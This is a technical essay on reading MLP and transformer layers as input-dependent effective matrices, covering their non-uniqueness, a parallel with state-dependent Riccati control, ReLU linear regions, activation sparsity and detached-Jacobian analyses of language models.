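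Normalization widens the gap between the effective matrix and the derivative. With normalization included, the MLP's output depends only on the direction of the residual vector r, so the combined function is homogeneous of degree k = 0. Its Jacobian therefore maps r to zero, while the effective matrix, with everything frozen, maps r to the full output. Multiplying the Jacobian by r to measure the residual stream's contribution would give zero, even though r is the block's only input.

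### Many matrices with the same output

Even the requirement that A(x) x = y doesn't determine A(x). Let Z be any matrix with Zx = 0. Then

(A(x) + Z) x = A(x) x + Zx = y

Conversely, if two matrices both send x to y, their difference sends x to zero, so every matrix that sends x to y has the form A(x) + Z, where Zx = 0.

The condition Zx = 0 means that every row of Z is perpendicular to x. Each of the d rows can vary in d − 1 independent directions, which leaves d(d − 1) free numbers. In Qwen3 8B, d is 4,096, so the output imposes only 4,096 constraints on the matrix's 16,777,216 entries and leaves 16,773,120 free numbers.

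Most choices of Z are arbitrary, but a SwiGLU layer has a natural alternative to the usual matrix. Since SiLU(g) = g σ(g), the gate branch also contains a linear factor, so we can freeze everything else:

y = [W_out diag(u ⊙ σ(g)) W_gate] x

In the example at x = (2, 1), the bracket has rows of about (3.95, −2.19) and (−2.19, 2.92), compared with (2.49, 0.73) and (−0.73, 0) for the usual matrix. Both matrices map x to (5.72, −1.46). Their difference has rows of about (1.46, −2.92) and (−1.46, 2.92), both perpendicular to x.

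These two matrices would lead to different interpretations of the layer. In the SVD of the usual matrix, the strongest component responds to the input direction (0.97, 0.26), so the two input coordinates reinforce each other. This component is about 13.5 times as strong as the other one. In the SVD of the alternative, the strongest component responds to (0.78, −0.62), so the coordinates oppose each other, and it is 4.8 times as strong as the other one.

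The rank is also open to choice. For any layer, the matrix y xᵀ / (xᵀx) sends x to y and has rank one (unless y is zero). A finding that effective matrices have low rank is therefore about a particular factorization and cannot be established from the output alone.

### The same problem in control theory

Control engineers have worked with matrices of this kind for decades. Suppose the state x of an aircraft or a chemical process changes at the rate f(x) when no control is applied. If f is linear and the cost is quadratic, solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation gives the best controller. For a nonlinear f with f(0) = 0, engineers write f(x) = A(x) x, which they call a state-dependent coefficient form. They treat A(x) as constant at the current state, solve the Riccati equation, apply the resulting control for a short time, and repeat. *Numerical Solutions for Stochastic Continuous-time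 Algebraic Riccati Equations* (2024) says the basic idea is to "simply hide nonlinearity". Çimen (2008), in *State-Dependent Riccati Equation (SDRE) Control*, traces the method to a 1962 paper by Pearson.

In one dimension, the form is unique away from zero and equals f(x)/x, the same quotient that defines a gate. Çimen points out that in higher dimensions, if A₁ and A₂ are valid forms, then αA₁ + (1 − α)A₂ is also valid for every number α. Saluzzi (2025), in *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, gives the general form as A₀ + Z, where Zx = 0, and gives the same number of free dimensions.

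All continuous choices of A(x) agree at x = 0, where they equal the Jacobian. This is useful to engineers who want to steer a system towards zero, but it helps little with a language model because normalization keeps the MLP's input away from zero.

The choice affects how well the controller works. In one of Saluzzi's examples, a two-variable oscillator, the first coordinate changes at the rate x₂. The first row of A(x) can then be (0, 1) or (−x₂, 1 + x₁), since −x₂x₁ + (1 + x₁)x₂ = x₂. Of these, only the first leads to an optimal controller. Sakayanagi, Nakaura and Sampei, in *Conservativeness of State-Dependent Riccati Inequality*, warn that a badly chosen form can leave a related design problem with no solution.

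Properties of the matrix can also differ from properties of the system. Çimen notes that the controllability of the chosen form may be unrelated to that of the original system. The system may also be unstable even if the matrix has stable eigenvalues at every state. The same caution applies in interpretability research to treating the eigenvalues of an effective matrix as properties of the layer.

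Control theory can choose between forms by comparing the cost of running the system. Saluzzi measures how far a form is from satisfying the equation for optimal control, then adjusts Z to remove the error. In an example with 100 state variables, changing two entries of the matrix was enough. The size of the change was 9.23 for one starting state and 5.74 for another, so the best form depended on the state. Language models have no agreed equivalent of this cost.

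### Keys and values

We can avoid the ambiguity by moving the brackets. The effective matrix groups a plain MLP as (W_out D(x) W_in) x. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, group it as W_out (D(x) W_in x). They call each unit's input weights a key, its output weights a value, and its activation a memory coefficient. Because W_out is fixed, this grouping doesn't require freezing anything. The coefficients are unambiguous even in a SwiGLU layer, since the product of the two branches is the same whichever one we treat as the gate.

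Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 hidden units per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen units, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, such as ending with a range of times. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fit some pattern. Lower layers mostly responded to surface features such as the last word, while upper layers responded more to topics.

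The evidence for the values is weaker. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top token with the token that followed the passage that most activated the unit. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and they matched in up to 3.5% of cases in the layers above. That is far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most units evidently don't store a simple prediction of the next token. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every unit's top token, so even if we understood each key and value, we would still have to explain how they combine.

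Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, extended this approach to newer models, including ones with gated MLPs. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. In Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers that used the model's own hidden units to detect concepts scored 0.876, against 0.879 for sparse autoencoder features. But a randomly initialized transformer scored 0.837, so these scores are weak evidence of what the model learned. Keeping only the ten largest activations recovered just 24% of the output's variance, so the output also depends on many units at once.

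Studying the keys and values separately also loses track of which key goes with which value. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, point out that shuffling which value is paired with which key changes the function the layer computes, but leaves any statistic of the keys or values alone unchanged. They used the Jacobian to study the pairs together. In GELU models with 405 million parameters, about 83% of the units had output weights that pointed against the input direction the unit responded to, compared with half before training. When they shuffled the output weights and resumed training, the output weights changed to fit the input weights they were now paired with.

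This is good evidence for studying input and output weights jointly, but not for using the effective matrix in particular. Oh and colleagues worked with the Jacobian, and the weights of a plain MLP already contain the input-output pairs.

### Is the matrix more than notation?

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue in *The Transformer Paradigm* that a transformer adapts what it learned in training to the current input by building new transformations and then applying them. They say this happens when the outputs of one network become the weights of another. Their worked example is an attention head, but a SwiGLU layer also fits the description because its gate projection computes numbers that multiply the outputs of the other branch.

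If we feed x to the gate projection of a gated MLP and a different vector x′ to the up projection, the output is exactly A(x) x′, for every x′. Of all the matrices that send x to y, only A(x) has this property, so it describes what the layer's parts would really do when given separate inputs. Freezing the up branch instead corresponds to a stranger experiment, which splits SiLU itself by holding σ(g) fixed while varying the g that multiplies it. A plain GELU or SiLU layer allows only this stranger kind of experiment, because one number determines both the gate and the value it multiplies. The idea of a transformation built for each input is therefore more convincing for gated MLPs.

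In a real model, however, both branches always receive the same vector. When that vector changes, the gates change too, so A(x) gives the wrong prediction. The model also never forms the matrix. A SwiGLU layer in Qwen3 8B needs about 151 million multiplications for its three projections, whereas multiplying out A(x) would take about 206 billion. Giunti and Garavaglia present their account as a redescription that does not replace the standard mathematics. The word "gate" is also a matter of convention. Ye and colleagues call the projection without the activation function the "gating matrix", the reverse of the usage here.

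We could instead look for a rule that depends only on the function the layer computes, and not on how we write it. One candidate is the average Jacobian on the straight line from zero to x. For any smooth layer with f(0) = 0,

f(x) = [∫₀¹ J(tx) dt] x

so the bracket is a valid effective matrix. In a plain MLP without biases, each unit's average slope between 0 and z is φ(z)/z, which is its gate, so the average Jacobian is A(x). This gives a reason for freezing the gates in plain layers that goes beyond convenience.

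For gated layers, the rule and the usual practice give different matrices. In a bilinear layer the rule gives ½J(x), and in the SwiGLU example it gives a matrix with rows of about (3.30, −0.88) and (−1.53, 1.61), which matches neither of the earlier matrices. The rule also requires a starting point, and normalization prevents the layer from receiving zero as an input. Attribution methods, which divide an output among the parts of the input, require the same kind of choice.

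The ambiguity disappears if we require the same matrix to work for x and all nearby inputs. Two matrices that agree on d linearly independent inputs are equal, and every neighbourhood of x contains d such inputs. A smooth layer generally has no matrix that meets this requirement. A bias-free ReLU layer has exactly one inside each linear region, and it is both A(x) and the Jacobian. With biases, the pair of matrix and effective bias is unique. How much this helps in practice depends on how far an input can move before it leaves its region.

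## How a ReLU layer divides its input space

In a ReLU layer, the matrix A(x) changes only when a hidden unit switches on or off. Unit j switches where its linear value is zero:

w_j · x + b_j = 0

The inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. It is a line if the input has two coordinates and a plane if it has three. A layer with m hidden units divides its input space with m hyperplanes. Two inputs on the same side of every hyperplane have the same activation pattern, so they share one matrix and one effective bias.

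The distance from x to the hyperplane of unit j is |w_j · x + b_j| divided by the length of w_j. In the toy layer at (2, 1), the three distances are 2, 1 and about 0.71, so the input can move up to about 0.71 in any direction without changing the matrix.

### Regions and activation patterns

Each region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose x and x′ have the same activation pattern. At a point between them, tx + (1 − t)x′ with t between 0 and 1, each unit's linear value is the same weighted average of its values at x and x′. That average is positive if both values are and nonpositive if neither is, so the activation pattern stays the same along the segment. Fixing whether a unit is active restricts the input to a half-space, and the region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each unit. Researchers call it a convex polytope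 even when it extends to infinity.

The same reasoning works for a whole ReLU network. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) record the state of every hidden unit and multiply out the matrices to get one linear classifier for each polytope. They offer this as a remedy for methods that explain a network by approximating it around an input, because those methods can give very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs. Their classifier is exact and is shared by all inputs in a polytope, but two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a boundary still get different classifiers.

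The toy layer has W_in with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), W_out with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and no biases. Its boundaries are the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂, which divide the plane into six wedges:

| Inputs | Units that are on | Rows of A(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ > 0 | 1, 2, 3 | (2, −1) and (−1, 2) |
| x₂ > x₁ > 0 | 1, 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| x₂ > 0 > x₁ | 2 | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
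| 0 > x₂ > x₁ | none | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |
| 0 > x₁ > x₂ | 3 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| x₁ > 0 > x₂ | 1, 3 | (2, −1) and (−1, 1) |

Three units could form eight on/off patterns, but two never occur. Units 2 and 3 cannot both be on while unit 1 is off, because x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ imply x₁ > 0. Nor can unit 1 be the only unit on.

Without biases, every hyperplane passes through the origin and every region is a cone, so multiplying the input by a positive number never changes which units are on. If the third unit has a bias of 2, its line moves to x₂ = x₁ + 2. The three lines then enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2), which is a seventh region where units 2 and 3 are on and unit 1 is off.

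### What changes at a boundary

When an input crosses the hyperplane of unit j, that unit's gate switches between 0 and 1. A(x) therefore gains or loses the rank-one matrix v_j w_jᵀ, and all its other terms stay the same.

In the toy layer without biases, when an input with positive coordinates crosses the line x₁ = x₂ from above, the matrix changes from the identity to the one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is v₃w₃ᵀ. It sends every point on the line to zero, so the two matrices give the same output there. For example, both map (1.5, 1.5) to itself. In a layer with biases, crossing neuron j's boundary also changes the effective bias by b_j v_j. The total change in the output is then (w_j · x + b_j) v_j, which is also zero on the boundary hyperplane.

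The layer's output therefore changes continuously with the input, even though the matrix can jump. The inputs (1.5, 1.499) and (1.5, 1.501) have almost the same output, but the top-left entry of the matrix is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Anyone who interprets individual entries has to decide how to interpret such a jump, since it has almost no effect on the layer's output nearby.

The jump is the same wherever the input crosses the hyperplane. Crossing x₁ = x₂ between the two wedges with negative coordinates changes the zero matrix into the one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the jump is again v₃w₃ᵀ. Each hyperplane has one fixed jump of rank at most one, and each matrix is the sum of the jumps of its active units. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) proved in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that these two facts generate every polynomial relation among the matrices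 of a layer. The theorem applies to layers without biases in which no unit has zero input weights and no two units have parallel input weights.

Their formula for the number of free dimensions, m(2d − 1) for m hidden units when input and output both have d coordinates, gives 9 for the toy layer. Nine numbers therefore determine all 24 entries of the six matrices in the table. A bias-free layer with the original transformer's sizes has 2,095,104 free dimensions, which is its number of weights minus one per hidden unit. The formula subtracts one per unit because doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the layer's output.

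Finkel and colleagues also showed that, in a single bias-free layer with m hidden units and d inputs, small changes to the weights neither add nor remove patterns exactly when any min(m, d) rows of W_in are linearly independent. Randomly drawn weights almost surely meet this condition.

### Counting the regions

Four lines in a plane, no two of them parallel and no three through one point, make 11 regions. The plane starts as one region, and the first line adds one more. Each later line crosses all the earlier ones, so the second adds two regions, the third three and the fourth four, for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11. Four units with these lines as boundaries have 16 conceivable on/off patterns, so five never occur.

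For n hyperplanes in d dimensions, the largest possible number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. In the example this is 1 + 4 + 6. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take the formula from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky, which also says that hyperplanes reach this maximum exactly when they are in general position. This means that they have no coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point.

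The plain MLP in Shazeer's comparison had 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units. With biases and weights in general position, a ReLU layer of that size has about 4.3 × 10^748 regions. Without biases, the hyperplanes all meet at the origin and the count is

2 [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

This gives 6 for the toy layer and about 2.2 × 10^748 for the larger one. RMSNorm restricts the layer's inputs to the surface of an ellipsoid around the origin, but every cone crosses that surface, so the number doesn't shrink.

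Most of the 2^3072 (about 5.8 × 10^924) conceivable patterns never occur, but those that do are still too numerous for us to list their matrices. A training run on 100 trillion tokens would give the layer at most 10^14 inputs, which would fall in only a tiny fraction of the regions.

### What depth adds

In the input space of a ReLU network, the boundary of a second-layer unit is flat inside each region of the first layer but usually bends where it enters another region, because the map from the input to that unit changes there. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call these boundaries "bent hyperplanes" in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. A bent boundary can cross a line several times, so depth allows many more regions.

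Montúfar and colleagues explain the gain as folding. Consider a layer with one input and two hidden units that computes

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The layer folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length, so whatever the next layer does on the interval happens twice, once in each half. Stacking ten of these layers uses 20 hidden units and cuts the interval into 2^10 = 1,024 pieces, while a single layer with 20 units can make at most 21. The same construction works in higher dimensions by folding each coordinate. An earlier paper, *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), showed that deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units.

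These results are about the best possible weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to such weights do not destroy the regions, so randomly chosen weights have some chance, though possibly a tiny one, of producing them.

Hanin and Rolnick proved that a ReLU network with N hidden units and d inputs has, on average over random weights, at most (TN)^d / d! regions per unit of volume when N is at least d, where T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the bound. The number of regions stays limited because a unit creates many regions only if it switches on and off many times as the input moves. Its value before the ReLU would have to cross zero each time, which requires very large slopes or carefully coordinated ones, and random weights rarely produce either.

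The theorem assumes that the weights and biases have continuous distributions, that units do not share weights, and that the slopes of the units and the probability densities of the biases are bounded. Training could break these bounds, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained small networks on MNIST and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, where N is the number of units, and changed little over 20 epochs. For a network with three layers of 20 units, N²/2 is 1,800, while the number of conceivable on/off patterns is about 10^18. The count also stayed close to its starting value in networks trained to memorize random or corrupted labels, even though these networks ought to benefit from extra regions.

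This result corrects expectations about depth, but it does not lower the count for a single MLP block. With one hidden layer, hyperplanes in general position always make the maximum number of regions, whatever the weights. Even the "few" regions of a deep network may be far too many to list. If the rule of thumb N^d / d! held for a stack of twelve ReLU layers with 3,072 units each and 768 inputs, it would allow about 10^1,623 regions, compared with 10^11,097 conceivable patterns.

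### How hard the exact count is

The formula for general position may not give the exact count for a particular layer, because the layer's hyperplanes may not be in general position. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. It is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and computer scientists do not expect a fast algorithm to exist. The proof builds a layer from any given set of hyperplanes through the origin. Counting is hard even for layers in which each unit computes the difference between two input coordinates, as the third unit of the toy layer does.

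They also found six definitions of a region in the literature that are not equivalent. Some count activation patterns, as here, and others count the pieces of the function that the network computes. The two counts can differ because two units can switch at the same hyperplane without bending the output, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. One of their example networks, with two inputs and six hidden units, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition.

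For a network with two hidden layers, deciding whether the function has more than one piece is NP-complete. With three or more, even roughly approximating the number of pieces is NP-hard. These worst-case results use specially built networks, and Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether pieces can be counted faster in networks trained by gradient descent.

Questions about a single region are much easier than counting all of them. One pass through the network with a given input gives the activation pattern, the matrix and the inequalities that define the region. Linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input produces a given pattern. Studying the matrices that a layer actually uses therefore doesn't require knowing the total number of regions.

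### Max-affine splines and smooth layers

The view of a ReLU unit as a choice between two affine functions belongs to a general account that Balestriero and Baraniuk set out in *Mad Max* (2018). Their max-affine spline operator computes each output coordinate k as

max over r of (a_kr · x + b_kr)

and they write the whole operator as A[x]x + B[x], where A[x] and B[x] collect the slopes and constants of whichever functions are largest at x. For the hidden layer of a ReLU MLP, A[x] is D(x) W_in. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of zero, and max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, have the same form. Any continuous piecewise affine map can be written this way if each of its output coordinates is a convex function. An MLP's final outputs need not be convex, because W_out may have negative entries, so the MLP is an operator of this kind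 followed by an affine map. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) describes a whole network as a composition of such operators, with a fixed affine map on each polyhedral region.

In this account, a gate indicates which affine function is largest. This gives all gates the same mathematical meaning, but the functions come from the trained weights, and the account does not explain why training produced those functions.

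The soft version uses the softmax average that gave SiLU earlier, so every function contributes at every input, and a band in which the gate changes gradually replaces each sharp boundary. For SiLU, the gate lies between 0.05 and 0.95 when the linear value is between about −2.9 and 2.9. For inputs outside the bands of all its units, a SiLU layer behaves much like a ReLU layer with the same weights. But bands can overlap, and the toy layer's input (2, 1) lies inside all three units' bands.

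### Boundaries from attention

The theorems so far cover networks built from ReLU layers, but a transformer also has attention, whose softmax is smooth. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) replace the softmax with its zero-temperature limit, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. They use tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition and ordinary addition replaces multiplication.

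A head scores each position by the dot product of a query vector q, computed at the current position, with that position's key vector k_i. Since

‖q − k_i‖² − ‖k_i‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q · k_i

the highest dot product belongs to the key with the smallest value of ‖q − k_i‖² − ‖k_i‖². Dividing a space according to such adjusted distances gives what geometers call a power diagram, whose cells are convex polyhedra. Inside a cell, the head returns one fixed vector. At a boundary it switches abruptly to another, so unlike a ReLU layer's output, the output of this idealized head jumps.

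For a transformer with H heads per layer, L layers and N tokens, where H is smaller than the dimension of the residual stream, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to N^(HL). For the original transformer, with 8 heads per layer and 6 layers, that would be N^48. This growth rate leaves out the factor contributed by the MLPs, which may be extremely large but does not depend on N.

Besides zero temperature, the theorem assumes that the keys stay fixed while a single query varies, that the MLPs use ReLU, and that there is no normalization. The upper bound also assumes that earlier layers never flatten a region so completely that a later boundary disappears inside it. In a real model the keys also depend on the input, so the boundaries are generally quadratic surfaces instead of flat ones.

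Su and Liu show that an ordinary softmax ranks the positions in the same order as the idealized head and approaches that head's output when one position scores far above the rest. If the top score, with the usual scaling, exceeds every other by at least δ, the output differs from the top-scoring position's vector by at most (N − 1)e^(−δ) times the largest distance between that vector and any other. With 1,000 tokens, the bound guarantees an error below 1% of that distance only if δ is at least 11.5. A head that spreads its attention over several positions is far from this limit.

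In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) show how to choose a transformer's weights so that it approximates any given network of max-affine units. Transformers can therefore approximate functions whose number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In this construction, attention computes the maxima and the MLPs supply affine maps, which is nearly the reverse of the usual account, where the MLP's activation function provides the nonlinearity. The construction proves that such weights exist, but it gives no reason to think that trained models use attention and MLPs in this way.

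### Giving a smooth model regions

GELU and SwiGLU layers have no linear regions. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) propose using an approximation to define such regions for them. They start at the unembedding, which computes each token's score as an affine function of the final vector. The final vectors for which a given token scores highest form a convex cell, and together these cells form a power diagram, also called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. Ma and Wolfinger treat each cell as a concept.

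Extending the cells back through the earlier layers requires the model to be piecewise linear. The paper starts with a transformer that reads a single token. With no other tokens to attend to, attention reduces to a fixed matrix, so with ReLU MLPs and without normalization, the whole map is piecewise linear. For smooth activations, the paper uses the universal approximation theorem to argue that, on any given dataset, ReLU networks can replace the activation functions while changing the output by less than a chosen ε. It then labels each region of the new model with the token that the region eventually leads to. When other tokens are present, the paper treats attention to them as a displacement that can move the vector into a region with a different label.

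The approximation exists, but it isn't unique. Replacing SiLU between −8 and 8 with straight segments that meet every 0.5 keeps the error below 0.016 and gives each hidden unit 33 parallel boundaries instead of none. Halving the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter and nearly doubles the number of boundaries. Shifting all the corners by 0.25 moves every boundary but leaves the error about the same. For SwiGLU, the replacement also has to approximate a product of two numbers. The regions therefore depend on the choice of approximation as well as on the model. The labels depend less on that choice, because every such approximation gives the same top token if ε is small compared with the gap between the two highest scores.

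Ma and Wolfinger's practical tool uses only the labels. To interpret an intermediate vector, it runs the vector through the remaining layers of the original model, with each position attending only to itself, and reports the top token. The tool does not build the ReLU approximation, so its success would not show that the regions describe the model.

### What the number of regions leaves out

Researchers introduced region counts to measure expressive power, and the maximum count sets an upper limit on it. To represent a function with 1,000 bends along a line, a network must be able to produce 1,001 pieces, and the folding example shows that a deep network can do this with far fewer units than a single wide layer.

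Region counts are much less useful for studying what a layer has learned. For a single ReLU layer in general position, the count depends only on the number of inputs and hidden units, so it is the same before and after training. W_out has no influence on the activation patterns, so shuffling the output weights, as Oh and colleagues did, would leave every region of a ReLU layer unchanged. The count also gives equal weight to a region that contains millions of training inputs and one that no text could reach. Experiments are needed to find out whether the regions that real inputs occupy correspond to anything meaningful, and what their matrices look like.

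## Effective matrices measured in trained language models

A ReLU layer's effective matrix has one term for each active unit, so the share of active units limits how complicated the matrix can be. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this share in two language models that use squared ReLU, whose gate is exactly zero whenever a unit's linear value is not positive. In a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters, about half of the hidden activations were zero at the start of training, as expected from random weights. The share of zeros soon rose to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, a pretrained model from Nvidia, 92.7% of the activations were zero on average, and the lowest average in any of 256 evaluation batches was 91.8%.

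The training objective does not reward these zeros. The effect has been known for some years in ReLU transformers, and Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of "lazy neurons" by Li and colleagues. The ReLU model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020 was less sparse, with 10% to 50% of a layer's units active on a typical input.

This sparsity limits the rank of A(x). MLP layers are typically three to five times as wide as the residual stream. Even in a layer five times as wide, if 7.3% of the units are active, their number is only about 36% of the residual stream's dimension, so A(x) has at most about 36% of full rank.

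Sparsity makes each matrix simpler, but many matrices are still possible because different tokens activate different units. If 223 of 3,072 units (7.3%) are active, there are about 5 × 10^345 ways to choose them.

### Small gates in GELU and SwiGLU models

A GELU or SiLU unit outputs exactly zero only if its linear value is zero, so in most current models practically every unit contributes a term to A(x), though many of these terms are small. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how many activations can be removed from a model with little loss of accuracy. Its rule keeps the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and sets the rest to zero. With activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and a fraction of 0.8, the rule keeps the first two and sets the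 other three to zero, a sparsity of 60%. A model's "critical sparsity" is the highest sparsity at which it retains 99% of its original accuracy.

The experiments covered Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 models on nine standard tasks. Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, but it varied considerably between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with the same architecture as Llama 3 8B, critical sparsity ranged from 32% to 83%, depending on the task and the activations removed, and it was lower in the ordinary Llama model.

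Mixture-of-experts models also have exact zeros, because the router skips most experts. In Qwen3 30B-A3B, the router alone removes about 94% of the possible terms. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the experts' critical sparsity was comparable to that of ordinary MLPs.

These results describe the layer's output better than they describe its effective matrix. In a gated MLP, the activation that enters W_out is the product of the gate and the up value. When a unit has a gate of 4 but an up value of 0.01, because x is nearly perpendicular to its input weights w_j, its activation is only 0.04 and removing it barely changes the output. But its term in A(x) is 4 times v_j w_jᵀ, which may be one of the largest terms in the matrix.

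Simplifying the matrix itself would require removing units with small gates. Szatkowski and colleagues found that Gemma 3 tolerated less of this than removing units with small products. It tolerated no more sparsity in the gates than in the raw input vector. So reproducing the output takes fewer terms than describing the matrix, and sparse activations in a gated model are not enough to show that A(x) is simple.

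### What moves a gate

The sparsity figures leave open why a particular unit is on. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, trace a unit's linear value back to earlier layers. Since the residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier blocks have written, the linear value is a sum too:

z = [c₁ (w · u₁) + c₂ (w · u₂) + …] / s(r) + b

Here w is the unit's input weights, u_i is the direction that earlier component i writes to, c_i is how strongly that component is active, and s(r) is the normalization scale. The components are mostly earlier hidden units and coordinates of attention outputs.

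They rank the components by the variance of each one's contribution across inputs, which is (w · u_i)² times the variance of c_i/s(r). A component with a dot product of 0.5 and a variance of 4 scores 1, while one with a dot product of 2 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.04. A component that is equally active on every input scores zero, however large its contribution, because it can't explain why the unit is on for some inputs and off for others.

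The ranking was tested by keeping only the top components for each unit and replacing the others with their average values. In GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 models, small subsets of components closely preserved the units' activations. At moderate sparsity, perplexity also stayed close to its original value when the replacement was applied in all layers at once. Units depended more on nearby layers than on distant ones.

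This partly explains the gates, which A(x) cannot explain by itself. It shows that a gate often depends on a manageable number of earlier activations. But each of those activations comes from a unit with its own gate, so a full explanation would have to continue back through the network.

### From image denoisers to language models

Reading a trained network as an input-dependent matrix first succeeded with images. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohan and colleagues (2019) removed the biases from ReLU denoising networks. Multiplying the Jacobian of such a network by the noisy image gives exactly the denoised image. Each row of the Jacobian contains the weights used to combine the input pixels into one output pixel, so researchers can view the row as a filter that the network has adapted to that image.

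The SVD is also easy to interpret here because the input and output are both images. Golden notes that matching left and right singular vectors in these denoisers are very similar. The network therefore passes some image patterns through and suppresses others, and the singular values measure how much of each pattern it keeps.

Golden applied this approach to language models by freezing the gates and the normalization scales. Mohan and colleagues had similarly treated the variance in batch normalization as a constant. To make the attention heads linear too, Golden held the softmax weights at their observed values, as Elhage and colleagues had done for models without MLPs.

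With everything frozen, the whole model becomes a sum of one matrix per input token:

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

The x's are the token embeddings, and y is the final vector that the unembedding converts into logits. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian, after the software command that marks a quantity as a constant. Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding but depends on the entire sequence, because all the tokens influence the attention weights and gates. In Llama 3.2 3B, where an embedding has 3,072 coordinates, each matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Computing the matrices for an eight-token input takes about 10 seconds on one GPU.

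### What the small error shows

Golden checked the reconstruction in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models. The first version of the paper went up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. The errors, relative to the size of the output, depended on the number format:

| Number format | Relative spacing of numbers | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | about 10^−3 | about 10^−3 |
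| float32 | about 10^−7 | about 10^−6 |
| float64 | about 2 × 10^−16 | about 10^−14 |

The error shrinks as arithmetic precision increases, as rounding error does. Once every nonlinear factor is a constant and there are no biases, the matrices must reproduce the output, even in a transformer with random weights. The tiny error therefore confirms that Golden's code froze the right quantities, but it is not evidence of what the models learned. A large error would have meant a bug or an overlooked nonlinearity.

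Any discovery about the models has to come from the matrices themselves. Golden examined their singular values and singular vectors.

### Low rank and decoded tokens

Golden measures dimensionality by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Later tokens had higher values in Qwen than in Llama, but both models' matrices were consistently low-rank by this measure.

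A stable rank of 1.01 means that the strongest component has about 99% of the total squared strength, but the matrix can still have many weaker components. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01 and an ordinary rank of 101.

Golden interpreted the components by translating their singular vectors into tokens. He passed the left singular vectors, which describe the output, through the unembedding, and compared the right singular vectors, which describe the input, with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The left singular vectors decoded to "most" and "first", among others, and the right ones to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt.

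The detached Jacobian's low rank and decodable singular vectors cannot by themselves show that it has captured the model's computation, because the trivial rank-one matrix y xᵀ / (xᵀx) would produce much the same results. With one such matrix for each token, and weights that add up to 1, the weighted sum reconstructs the output exactly. The left singular vectors then decode to the predicted token and the right ones to the input tokens, regardless of how the model computes the output.

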